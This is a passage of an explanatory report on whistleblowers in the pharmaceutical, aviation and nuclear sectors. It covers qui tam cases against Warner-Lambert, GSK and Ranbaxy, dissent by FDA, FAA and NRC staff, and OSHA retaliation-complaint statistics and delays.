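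Some of this promotion was dangerous as well as wasteful. The company recommended Neurontin as the sole treatment for epilepsy after the FDA had rejected that use. It also recommended the drug for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better. A patient who took Neurontin instead of an effective medicine could have gone on having seizures or manic episodes.

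Franklin worked for Warner-Lambert as a medical liaison. The company presented its liaisons to doctors as scientific experts in a particular disease, often falsely. Franklin left after a few months and sued in late 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer to Plead Guilty to Illegal Marketing*. The Department of Justice's account does not mention any complaint to his managers.

The case took more than seven years to settle. In the settlement agreement, the Department of Justice alleged that the illegal promotion began in July 1995 and continued until June 2001, more than four years after Franklin sued. Neurontin sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002. Illegal marketing does not explain all of that growth, since the drug was new in 1994, but the Washington State Attorney General put off-label use at about 90 per cent of the total.

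In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, agreed to plead guilty to two crimes and pay $430 million. This included a criminal fine of $240 million and $83.6 million to repay the federal share of Medicaid's losses, and the rest went to the states. Franklin received about $24.64 million.

### Cheryl Eckard and the Cidra plant

Eckard was a quality assurance manager at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which made medicines at a large plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. Prosecutors alleged that the plant had failed to keep microorganisms out of Kytril, a sterile anti-nausea drug, and Bactroban, an ointment for skin infections. Tablets of the antidepressant Paxil CR split apart, so some patients may have swallowed a piece with no active ingredient. Avandamet, a diabetes drug, sometimes contained too much or too little of its active ingredient. The plant also put tablets of different drugs or strengths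 in the same bottle. These details come from the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*.

According to WBUR (2010), Eckard said she had warned GSK about the problems and that it fired her instead of dealing with them. She went to the FDA and filed her suit in 2004, according to JURIST's *GlaxoSmithKline settles false-claim lawsuit for $750 million* (2010). In March 2005 US marshals seized stocks of Paxil CR and Avandamet, and GSK later closed the plant. GSK settled in October 2010, after more than six years of investigation and negotiation, according to CPHI Online's *GSK agrees US$750m fine over former Puerto Rico plant*.

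A GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty and pay $150 million, and GSK paid another $600 million to settle the civil claims. Eckard received about $96 million, or 22 per cent of the federal government's $436.44 million share of the civil settlement.

WBUR reported that no patients were known to have become ill because of the plant's faults, but that such cases would be hard to trace. For example, if half an antidepressant tablet does nothing, the patient and her doctor will probably conclude that the drug does not work for her.

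### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Thakur joined Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, in June 2003. In August 2004 the company's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to compare its manufacturing data with what it had told regulators around the world. The World Health Organization (WHO) had just found that a contractor's tests of Ranbaxy's HIV drugs gave identical results for different patients.

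*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a *Fortune* investigation, draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents to describe what Thakur's team found. Of 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight. In late 2004 Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated some of the data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the suspect drugs and telling regulators. The directors did not back him, and he resigned within two days.

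The internal report was about as strong as one could be, because it came from the head of research, included documents and reached the board. But the directors already had reason to know that the remedy would be expensive.

Thakur had lost his protector. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and in April 2005 the company accused him of looking at pornography on his office computer. He said the company's IT staff had planted the evidence, and he resigned. He feared for his family's safety and paid for a guard outside his home day and night.

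The table shows what happened after he contacted regulators. The dates of the FDA's main actions come from its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, the date of the suit from Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), and the other dates from Eban.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2005 | Thakur writes to regulators in several countries under a false name, and soon afterwards to the head of the FDA |
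| October 2005 | The FDA's drug division requests high-priority inspections |
| February 2006 | Inspectors find that the Paonta Sahib plant routinely discards raw data |
| 15 June 2006 | The FDA sends a warning letter and stops considering new applications for drugs from that plant |
| 14 February 2007 | FDA criminal investigators search Ranbaxy's US headquarters |
| April 2007 | Thakur files his suit under seal |
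| 16 September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second plant, Dewas |
| 25 February 2009 | The FDA requires Ranbaxy to prove that its applications from Paonta Sahib are truthful |
| 25 January 2012 | The Department of Justice files a consent decree against the company |
| 13 May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty, and Thakur's suit becomes public |

Ranbaxy therefore went on importing drugs from the two plants for three years and a month after Thakur's first letter. During that time, the FDA approved 11 of the 30 drugs it later blocked. When it blocked them, it did not recall the stock already in American pharmacies.

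Thakur's information helped FDA inspectors find violations. They had visited Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. When they returned 14 months later, they knew where to look and found serious violations within five days. They did so even though the FDA had given the company almost three months' notice, and Thakur had warned that senior managers were at the plants producing documents for the visit.

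The FDA was much slower to act against drugs it had already approved. Ten days after a conference call with Thakur, it announced its approval of a Ranbaxy HIV drug for children. An official told him that the agency had approved the drug before he contacted it and that only proof of fraud could reverse the approval. The agency later told Eban that it had acted appropriately, within its authority and on the evidence it had. Its commissioner said in 2008 that the samples the FDA had tested met their specifications. But the FDA's own tests had shown that Sotret, an acne drug, broke down long before its expiry date.

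Ranbaxy's subsidiary admitted that it kept distributing a batch of Sotret for 13 months after learning in January 2003 that the batch had failed a stability test. It also admitted giving the FDA false dates for tests of several antibiotics, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. These admissions cover far less than Thakur alleged, and the settlement left the rest undecided. No executive faced criminal charges.

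Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle the civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21 per cent of the federal part of the civil settlement. The FDA had let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which it made at an American factory that was not under investigation. Sales of the generic in its first six months came to $600 million, more than the whole settlement.

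### Brook Jackson and the vaccine trial

Ventavia, a contractor in the vaccine trial, fired Jackson on the day she contacted the FDA. She sued four months later, alleging among other things that the company had falsified data.

The trial court dismissed her case. She appealed to the Fifth Circuit on 3 September 2024 (PacerMonitor, 2024) and lost there too. She has received no settlement, no relator's share and no compensation for losing her job.

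Subsidiaries of GSK and Ranbaxy pleaded guilty, which gives outsiders good reason to believe much of what Eckard and Thakur reported. Nobody has made a comparable admission in Jackson's case, and no trial tested her evidence.

### Interviews with successful relators

For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed whistleblowers who had sued drug companies on the government's behalf. With help from the Department of Justice, they identified 17 cases that drug companies had settled between January 2001 and March 2009 for a total of more than $6 billion. Court records named 42 whistleblowers (Bankhead, 2010), and 26 of them gave interviews.

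Twenty-two of the 26 relators had worked inside the companies, and 18 of those 22 had first tried to get the problem fixed internally. According to AAPC, an association of medical coders, 82 per cent came under pressure from their company, and only six relators had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Thirteen described health problems they attributed to stress. *Money not major incentive for whistle-blowers* (Emery, 2010) reported the researchers' warning that this strain might deter others with good evidence.

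The relators said they had acted for integrity, patients' safety and justice, not for the reward, and some had feared being blamed for the fraud themselves. Lawyers who defend companies were unconvinced. Drug and Device Law (2010), a blog on product liability, dismissed the study as a summary of 26 conversations. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) found the claim about motives "difficult to accept" and pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from settlements with several drug makers in December 2010. Ven-a-Care is a poor comparison, though, because it was a business suing other companies, not an employee who could lose a job.

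The study's sample is a bigger problem. Everyone in it had already won a settlement, and people who have received a large sum may prefer to remember that they acted on principle. The sample leaves out relators like Jackson whose cases failed, and their experiences may well have been worse. It also leaves out employees whose managers listened, so the 18 internal complaints don't show that complaining internally is usually futile.

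### Do rewards help to expose dangers?

Critics object that the reward depends on the government's losses, not on the danger to patients. Suppose a quality manager who earns $150,000 a year expects a lawsuit to cost her ten years' pay, or $1.5 million. If she has a one-in-four chance of winning and would get 20 per cent of the money recovered, suing makes financial sense only if the government could recover at least $30 million (ignoring tax, legal fees and compensation for retaliation). If a fault might kill ten people but has cost Medicare only $2 million, the recovery would probably fall far short of that.

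The record gives this objection some support. Eckard's lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, say in *Pharmaceuticals* that hers was the first successful use of the whistleblower law over breaches of manufacturing standards. If they are right, no whistleblower won a case about how a company made its drugs until 24 years after Congress strengthened the law in 1986. Almashat and colleagues found, in a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, that the largest share of the penalties states collected from drug companies was for overcharging state health programmes, mainly Medicaid.

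Off-label cases such as Franklin's can concern both billing and safety, but most of the people who bring them work in sales. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, a study of 41 complaints by 55 whistleblowers, found that 71 per cent of the whistleblowers were sales representatives and 20 per cent were sales or accounting managers. The rest were doctors from outside the companies. None worked in drug safety or research, where employees are more likely to see evidence of harm.

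Another objection is that the seal keeps patients from learning of a danger while the government investigates. Thakur's complaint was secret for six years. But a seal does not stop the FDA from acting. Marshals seized GSK's tablets more than five years before Eckard's case settled. The seal also can't explain the first 20 months of delay at Ranbaxy, because Thakur had not yet sued. The criminal investigation was also secret, independently of the seal. After the search in 2007, David Nelson, an investigator for a congressional committee, asked the FDA what was going on. He said an official assured him that it had nothing to do with drug quality.

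Supporters of rewards reply that most of these cases would never have reached court without them. Whistleblowers start 90 per cent of the Department of Justice's health fraud cases, according to KFF Health News. Almashat and colleagues found that qui tam cases accounted for 9 per cent of drug companies' payouts to the government from 1991 through 2000, and 67 per cent from 2001 through 2010. These figures show how much the government relies on whistleblowers, but some of them might have reported the fraud without a reward.

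Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to separate the two in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Qui tam suits are often possible in health care because the government pays many of the bills.

This large difference is the best evidence that rewards lead more employees to report. But these are shares of discovered frauds. If employees exposed 14 frauds in each of two industries, and outsiders exposed 20 in one and 86 in the other, the employees' shares would be 41 and 14 per cent even though they were equally willing to report. Health care may also differ in other ways, such as its professional ethics. And the study counted only frauds, so it does not show whether rewards also lead employees to report dangers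 that cost the government little.

Thakur's case suggests that a reward can matter more for the lawsuit than for the first warning. He said he had no idea what a whistleblower was until 2007, when he found a lawyer through an organisation that helps whistleblowers. By then he had been giving the FDA information for well over a year, and its investigators had already searched Ranbaxy's offices. The prospect of a reward may have helped him get a lawyer and persist for six more years. Unannounced inspections might have got Ranbaxy's drugs off the market sooner, but a reward could hardly have done so, because the FDA already had his warning.

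## What happens when the whistleblower works for the regulator?

Dinesh Thakur told the FDA in August 2005 that Ranbaxy had invented test data, and the company kept importing drugs from the suspect plants for another three years. The effect of a company insider's report depends on the agency that receives it, especially on the inspectors and scientists who judge how serious the problem is. Sometimes these employees see a danger and their managers disagree, as happened when FAA specialists objected to parts of the 737 MAX.

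### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The Whistleblower Protection Act has protected most civilian federal employees since 1989. It covers reports of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An FDA scientist can therefore safely report a danger even if no one has broken a rule, which an aircraft engineer relying on AIR21 cannot. The contributing-factor test applies to retaliation claims under the Act. If she faces retaliation, the scientist can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal staff and can seek a remedy from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes.

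Congress strengthened the Act in November 2012. It now covers reports that an employee makes as part of her ordinary duties, and some reports that managers have censored research. Its enforcement has since become less secure. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel and a member of the board, and for several months afterwards the board had too few members to decide appeals.

The Act protects the scientist's job, but her managers still decide what the agency does about the danger.

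### David Graham and Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year, its VIGOR trial found about five times as many heart attacks among patients on a high dose of Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA did not add the trial's heart findings to Vioxx's label until April 2002.

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, studied the question with researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group. They searched the records of about 1.4 million Californians who had taken painkillers of this type, found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease, and compared these patients with similar people who had not fallen ill. In the version they published in *The Lancet* in 2005, patients on high-dose Vioxx had about three times the risk of people who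 had stopped taking such painkillers. Few patients took the high dose, so the true risk could have been anywhere from just above the same to about eight times as high.

Graham planned to present the results at a conference in France in August 2004 and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He later testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting. He said the head of the Office of New Drugs, which approves medicines, suggested that he alter his conclusions because the FDA was not considering a warning against the high dose. FDA officials defended the exchanges as normal scientific review.

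Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale worldwide on 30 September 2004, after another of its trials, APPROVe, found that the standard dose roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke compared with a placebo.

Graham told the Senate Finance Committee on 18 November that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases of heart disease in the United States, and that 30 to 40 per cent of the people affected had probably died. His earlier report had put the number of cases at nearly 28,000. He reached the higher range by applying the risks from Merck's trials to everyone who had taken the drug.

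At the lower of the two background rates in the *Lancet* paper, 7.9 in every 1,000 patients would have had a heart attack each year without Vioxx. Doubling that risk for the standard dose adds 7.9 cases, and multiplying it by five for the high dose adds 31.6. About 17.6 per cent of prescriptions were for the high dose, so the average is about 12 extra cases per 1,000 patients a year. At that rate, 88,000 cases would require about 7.3 million patient-years of Vioxx use, which is plausible for 107 million prescriptions. The paper's higher background rate, 12.4 per 1,000, gives the top of the range.

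The result depends heavily on the assumed risks. If naproxen did protect the heart, VIGOR exaggerated the harm done by Vioxx. With a threefold risk at the high dose instead of a fivefold one, the lower estimate falls to about 68,000. Merck also maintained that the danger appeared only after 18 months of continuous use, and many patients had taken the drug for less time. If true, this would have greatly reduced the total, but in 2006 Merck had to correct an error in the statistical analysis behind the claim. Graham's range is a projection, not a count of patients, and it could be wrong by tens of thousands, though even his first, much lower figure would have been a public health disaster.

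Graham's main complaint was about how the FDA was organised. The Office of New Drugs had approved Vioxx, and it also decided whether new evidence justified a warning or a withdrawal. Graham's office could only advise it. Restricting a drug soon after approving it may look like admitting a mistake, so the officials who approved it have a reason to doubt the new evidence.

Congress dealt with part of this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The Act let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval, which it had previously had to negotiate with the company. It also required the agency to build a system for detecting harm in the records of millions of patients, much as Graham had done with Kaiser's. When the FDA approves certain new drugs, it must now publish a summary of disagreements within the review team and how it resolved them. Managers may not alter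 a reviewer's finished scientific review, and an employee whose supervisor takes more than 30 days to clear an article may submit it to a journal with a disclaimer. But Congress did not create the separate drug-safety centre that some senators wanted, so the power to restrict a drug stayed close to the people who had approved it.

Graham kept his job at the FDA, and in 2010 he published another large study, on the heart risks of the diabetes drug Avandia.

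### The device reviewers whose computers the FDA monitored

In October 2008, nine scientists who reviewed medical devices for the FDA wrote to a House committee, alleging that managers had pressed them to approve devices they considered unsafe or ineffective. The dispute was still going on in January 2011, when *FDA Scientist In Danger of Losing Her Job*, a post by whistleblower campaigners at Whistleblower Network News, reported that a doctor with 23 years at the agency faced dismissal after going to Congress.

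Meanwhile, the FDA suspected some of the group of leaking companies' confidential information to the press. In 2010 it installed software on five scientists' work computers to record their keystrokes and take screenshots. The software captured messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists, and draft complaints to the Office of Special Counsel. The scope of the operation became public in 2012, after a contractor accidentally posted about 80,000 pages of the collected material online.

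An agency that reads a whistleblower's letters to Congress learns who is helping her and what she will allege next. The FDA must protect trade secrets, and federal employees have little privacy on government computers. But in 2014 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department reported that the agency, though it had reason to worry about leaks, had not properly considered beforehand whether such broad monitoring was lawful or necessary.

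Paul Hardy, a biomedical engineer in the group, had even less protection than his colleagues. He was an officer in the Commissioned Corps of the Public Health Service, a uniformed service that lends hundreds of its members to the FDA. Hardy told members of Congress about safety problems with a device for detecting breast cancer. The FDA then began a criminal investigation of him for releasing information without permission, and the Public Health Service fired him, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed in *Public Health Service Employees Not Subject to Whistleblower Protections* (Gaffney, 2012). The Office of Special Counsel intervened, but the Whistleblower Protection Act did not cover uniformed officers. Carolyn Lerner, then the Special Counsel, said the loophole "undermines public health and safety".

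Congress narrowed the gap in July 2012, four months after Gaffney's article, by extending the military whistleblower statute to commissioned officers of the Public Health Service. The statute forbids retaliation for reports to Congress or an inspector general, among other recipients. But an officer who faces retaliation complains to the department's inspector general and has no access to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Two FDA reviewers who report the same faulty device can therefore still have different remedies if only one of them is a commissioned officer.

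### The Southwest inspectors

FAA rules required Southwest Airlines to check older Boeing 737s regularly for cracks in the fuselage. In March 2007, the airline told the agency that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, which had made nearly 60,000 flights since the previous June. The FAA supervisor who oversaw the airline's maintenance let it keep flying them. They made another 1,451 flights before Southwest finished checking them, and six were found to have cracks.

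Southwest had reported the lapse under a programme that spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and have already stopped it. Like the pilots' immunity for reports to NASA, the programme relies on somebody checking that the conditions are met. The supervisor responsible for checking ignored the conditions and accepted the disclosure while the violation was continuing.

Two inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, reported this within the FAA and then took it to Congress. Boutris told a House committee in April 2008 that he had raised concerns about Southwest's maintenance for years and that his supervisor had blocked him. Peters said that a manager had come to his office, remarked on a photograph of his family and warned him not to risk his career and that of his wife, who also worked for the FAA. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine against Southwest in March 2008, a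 year after the airline's disclosure. By then the committee was already investigating. Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended that an independent team examine safety concerns raised by FAA staff. In 2012 Congress created an office within the FAA to do this. That office, now the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations, also takes reports from airline and manufacturing employees. An inspector in Boutris's position can now go to investigators who do not answer to his supervisor. The investigators can recommend a remedy, but the FAA's administrator decides whether to adopt it.

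### How NRC staff register a dissent

Of the three agencies, the NRC has the most formal procedures for handling disagreement among its staff. An engineer should first raise the issue with her supervisor. If that doesn't resolve it, the next step depends on whether the agency has already made a decision.

If the disputed document is still a draft, an employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a "non-concurrence", which becomes part of the record. Under the rules the NRC (2020) adopted, the senior manager above the person due to sign the document decides on the non-concurrence.

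If the agency has already taken a position, the engineer can file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a directive. A programme manager screens the submission and may try to settle it informally. If it is not settled that way, a panel of experts who have not worked on the issue examines it and writes a report. The engineer has a say in setting up the panel. The head of the relevant office or region, or a deputy, then makes the decision and explains it to her. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

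Michael Peck was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, when its owner reported new findings about nearby earthquake faults. Peck argued that these faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the reactors should stay shut until the owner proved they could withstand it. The NRC held that the plant had already been shown to survive shaking at least as strong from another fault. Peck pursued his dissent as far as he could, filing a non-concurrence and then, in 2013, a differing professional opinion. The panel that reviewed his opinion disagreed with him. In 2014 the head of the NRC's reactor office and then the executive director also ruled against him, and the reactors kept running.

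Peck also complained that the NRC had retaliated against him by passing him over for other posts. Section 211 has listed the NRC as a covered employer since 2005, but in 2021 a federal appeals court held that Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from such claims. The NRC therefore cannot be made to answer a Section 211 complaint, even though it punishes power companies for retaliation under the nuclear statutes.

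### The 2026 revision

The NRC introduced a faster version of these procedures, which it calls the Differing Views Program, on 6 March 2026. Congress had asked for changes in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, so that the effect of a dissent on the agency's decisions and schedules would match its importance to safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets:

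| | Before | Target from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 business days, a goal the NRC did not always meet | 11 to 21 business days |

The agency saves some of the time by relieving the staff who handle a dissent of their other work, which is hard to object to. It also checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the new process would not make reviews less thorough. His evidence on speed is two trial cases, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days.

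The riskier change is a screening tool that rates each dissent as low, medium or high in significance. In a 2025 report to Congress, the NRC said it would record low-rated issues and close them without further action, review medium ones, and move high ones to other procedures. But engineers and managers often disagree about how significant a problem is. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors knew about the clogged filters but did not realize they were a sign of a hole in the reactor lid. An engineer who had suspected the connection would have needed time and an expert panel to prove it, and a quick low rating could have closed her case first.

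According to the same report, the new process would abolish appeals. Employees had filed 63 differing professional opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal had changed the outcome. The NRC concluded that appeals took more resources than they were worth. But 25 appeals in about 17 years is roughly one every eight months, a small burden for an agency that makes thousands of decisions a year. The low success rate may mean that the first decisions were sound, or that executives rarely overrule the people who report to them. Managers may also take more care over a decision when they know it can be reviewed.

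The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that favours new reactors, supported faster decisions, responses matched to the importance of the issue, and ways to settle disputes without escalating them. Critics of the wider overhaul fear that speed will reduce safety. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Congress wants to turn the nuclear regulator into the US industry’s cheerleader* (2024) argued that the ADVANCE Act would lead NRC engineers to put efficiency first, because it required the agency to add to its mission a promise not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

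The agency's leadership has changed as well. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC fired King's predecessor, and that President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, after he spoke out against cuts to the federal workforce. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House. The White House replied that overregulation had stifled nuclear power for decades. An engineer who has seen senior people lose their posts may hesitate to file a dissent, even if the agency promises to answer it quickly.

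A recent dissent concerned the NRC's inspection programme. NRC staff proposed to change the test for whether a fault found at a plant is "more than minor", and somebody filed a non-concurrence. The staff told the commissioners that they had considered the objection. The commissioners approved new screening criteria on 25 March 2026, according to a memorandum from their acting secretary. The dissenter apparently lost, but the commissioners knew about the disagreement when they decided.

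### Who decides the dispute?

An employee is unlikely to win a dispute when the person she disagrees with decides the outcome. Graham was in that position because the office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether his findings called for action. The Southwest inspectors were too, because their supervisor had let the aircraft fly. The FAA's reporting office now separates the investigation from the original decision, but the head of the agency still makes the final decision.

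The NRC's non-concurrence process comes closer to an independent ruling, since the manager who decides is one level above the person signing the document. An independent panel reviews a differing professional opinion, but it only advises. The decision belongs to the head of an office that may well have taken the disputed position. The appeal to the executive director was the safeguard against this, so abolishing it removes that protection as well as a delay.

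Going outside the agency only partly solves the problem. If the Office of Special Counsel finds a federal employee's warning credible, it can require the head of her agency to investigate and report. It then sends the report to the President and Congress with its own view of whether the findings are reasonable. But it has neither the authority nor the expertise to overrule the agency on whether a drug is safe or a reactor can withstand an earthquake. Graham, the device reviewers and the Southwest inspectors all eventually took their concerns to Congress, which can at least hold a public hearing.

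## How often do retaliation complaints succeed?

OSHA handles retaliation complaints from nuclear and aviation workers, and from employees who rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud statute. It publishes the number of complaints and their outcomes for each statute. OSHA very rarely rules for the employee, but many more complaints end in a settlement. As of May 2026, the newest figures on its statistics page were for fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023.

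### How many complaints OSHA investigates

OSHA first screens each complaint. If it decides to investigate, it "dockets" the case.

| Cases docketed, by fiscal year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 (aviation) | 88 | 80 | 67 | 57 | 61 | 64 |
| Section 211 (nuclear) | 31 | 25 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 155 | 125 | 143 | 69 | 85 | 106 |
| All statutes | 3,007 | 3,091 | 3,448 | 2,556 | 2,815 | 3,243 |

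The table has no row for drugs because no statute specifically protects drug workers. It does have a row for the food safety law, where cases rose from 50 to 86. If a statistician at a listed drug company complained under Sarbanes-Oxley, her case would be counted in that law's row, with nothing to distinguish it from a bank analyst's. If she sued under the False Claims Act, her case would not appear in the table because it would go straight to court.

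### Rulings and settlements

Adding up OSHA's six yearly tables of outcomes gives these totals for fiscal 2018 to 2023:

| Outcome | AIR21 | Section 211 | Sarbanes-Oxley | All statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 13 (2.7%) | 2 (1.3%) | 9 (1.1%) | 203 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 81 (16.7%) | 43 (27.0%) | 156 (19.4%) | 4,570 (24.0%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68.2%) | 91 (57.2%) | 466 (58.0%) | 10,808 (56.9%) |
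| Withdrawn | 60 (12.4%) | 17 (10.7%) | 83 (10.3%) | 3,097 (16.3%) |
| Taken to federal court | 0 | 6 (3.8%) | 89 (11.1%) | 325 (1.7%) |
| Total | 484 | 159 | 803 | 19,003 |

Aviation workers won a finding of merit in 2.7 per cent of cases and nuclear workers in 1.3 per cent. If settlements also count as wins, the rates are 19 per cent for aviation and 28 per cent for nuclear power. Most of the nuclear lead comes from the first three years, when nuclear workers succeeded in 32 per cent of cases and aviation workers in 21 per cent. From 2021 to 2023 the rates were 19 and 18 per cent, and the nuclear figure was based on only 47 outcomes. These numbers are too small to show that either statute now works better for complainants.

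Neither way of counting measures how many deserving complaints succeed. An employer who expects to lose has reason to settle before OSHA rules, so the cases that reach a ruling may be the weaker ones, which would make the merit rate too pessimistic. But a settlement may be a year's pay or a small sum to end a nuisance, and the tables do not give amounts. An employee may withdraw a complaint because she has found another job or run out of money.

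Suppose OSHA closes 100 cases, and in 30 of them the employer really did retaliate. OSHA finds merit in 2, and employers settle 20. The published success rate would be 22 per cent, however many of those 22 employees had suffered retaliation. If all of them had, 73 per cent of the employees who suffered retaliation got something. If employers settled good and bad claims alike, only 6 of the 20 settlements went to employees who had suffered retaliation. Together with the 2 merit findings, that means only 27 per cent of them got something.

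The tables also leave out the complaints that OSHA never docketed. In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352, or about 24 per cent, according to its budget request for 2027. Many of the others belonged to another agency or came too late, so they shouldn't all be counted as defeats. But the quarter of cases that end in a ruling or settlement in the employee's favour is a quarter of the docketed cases only.

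### How long OSHA takes

OSHA usually takes far longer than the 30 days it has for a nuclear complaint or the 60 it has for an aviation one. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015) examined 4,475 investigations of complaints that OSHA had received between October 2012 and March 2014:

| Time limit in the statute | Investigations | Over the limit | Average overrun |
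|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 174 | 153 (88%) | 212 days |
| 60 days | 1,747 | 1,345 (77%) | 180 days |
| 90 days | 2,554 | 1,708 (67%) | 146 days |

More than a third of the overdue cases were still open when the auditors collected their data, so the final delays were longer than recorded. OSHA officials told the auditors that they did not regard the time limits as legal requirements, and that courts had not penalised the agency for missing them. For fiscal 2016, OSHA set a goal of 360 days, six times the limit under AIR21.

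OSHA's whistleblower investigations took an average of 150 days in a 2010 audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General and 238 days in its 2015 audit. The office's *OSHA Needs to Improve Its Handling of Whistleblower Complaints During the Pandemic* (2020) gives an average of 279 days for early 2020. Investigators said they could handle no more than 20 open cases well, but some had 45. At a 2019 meeting with OSHA, Scott King of a mechanics' union described a member who had been off the job for ten months during a case and had to find other income.

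The worst figures come from OSHA's San Francisco region, where a former whistleblower investigator for the agency had alleged that managers were failing to protect complainants. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) found no misconduct, and found some merit in only one of the investigator's 72 specific allegations. But of the 75 cases the auditors sampled, 88 per cent exceeded the time limit, by an average of 634 days, and in 40 investigators made errors in identifying or contacting witnesses. The former investigator had picked 15 of the cases, so the sample probably looks somewhat worse than the region as a whole. Caseloads there had also been about double the national average.

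Delay can affect safety as well as the employee's income, because OSHA is supposed to tell the responsible agency about the hazard behind a retaliation complaint. The 2015 audit found that OSHA took an average of 197 days to pass alleged violations to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, and about 960 days in one case. OSHA disputed the auditors' testing method, but the auditors said it offered no evidence for its objection. The figures also cover trucking and railways, so they do not show how long referrals to the FAA took.

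### Staffing since 2023

OSHA's whistleblower programme had the equivalent of 145 full-time staff in 2023, 130 in 2024 and 114 in 2025, according to the five-year history in its budget request. Another table in the same document gives 141 for 2025. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, uses the figure of 114 and reports that investigators' caseloads are still growing.

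OSHA nevertheless reports that it set up special teams to deal with its oldest cases and that the average age of its pending cases fell from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in 2025. Employees could still be waiting ten months for a decision, because the average measures only how long undecided cases have been open so far. For example, if OSHA received one complaint a day and decided each after exactly 300 days, its pending cases would be about 150 days old on average.

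For fiscal 2026, OSHA planned to complete 2,574 cases, down from 3,245 the year before. If it docketed as many new cases as in 2025, it would end the year with nearly 800 more open cases than it started with.

The administration has also proposed moving the investigation of complaints under AIR21, Section 211 and 22 other statutes from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Department of Labor. OSHA would keep only complaints under its own workplace safety law, and it argues that the other statutes have slowed those cases down. It would give up 38 of its 114 whistleblower staff, roughly in proportion to the other statutes' share of complaints, which is about 30 per cent. But the new office would also have several unrelated duties. Richard Miller, a former adviser to House Democrats, predicted that "those other cases are going to rot", as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office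 Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) reported in April. Labour lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the Secretary of Labor could probably make the move without Congress.

### Judges, appeals and Sarbanes-Oxley

OSHA's tables don't show what happens to a complaint after OSHA decides it. John Barnett's complaint against Boeing, for example, presumably counts as one of the 56 aviation complaints that OSHA dismissed in fiscal 2021, although an administrative law judge later let it proceed and Boeing eventually settled.

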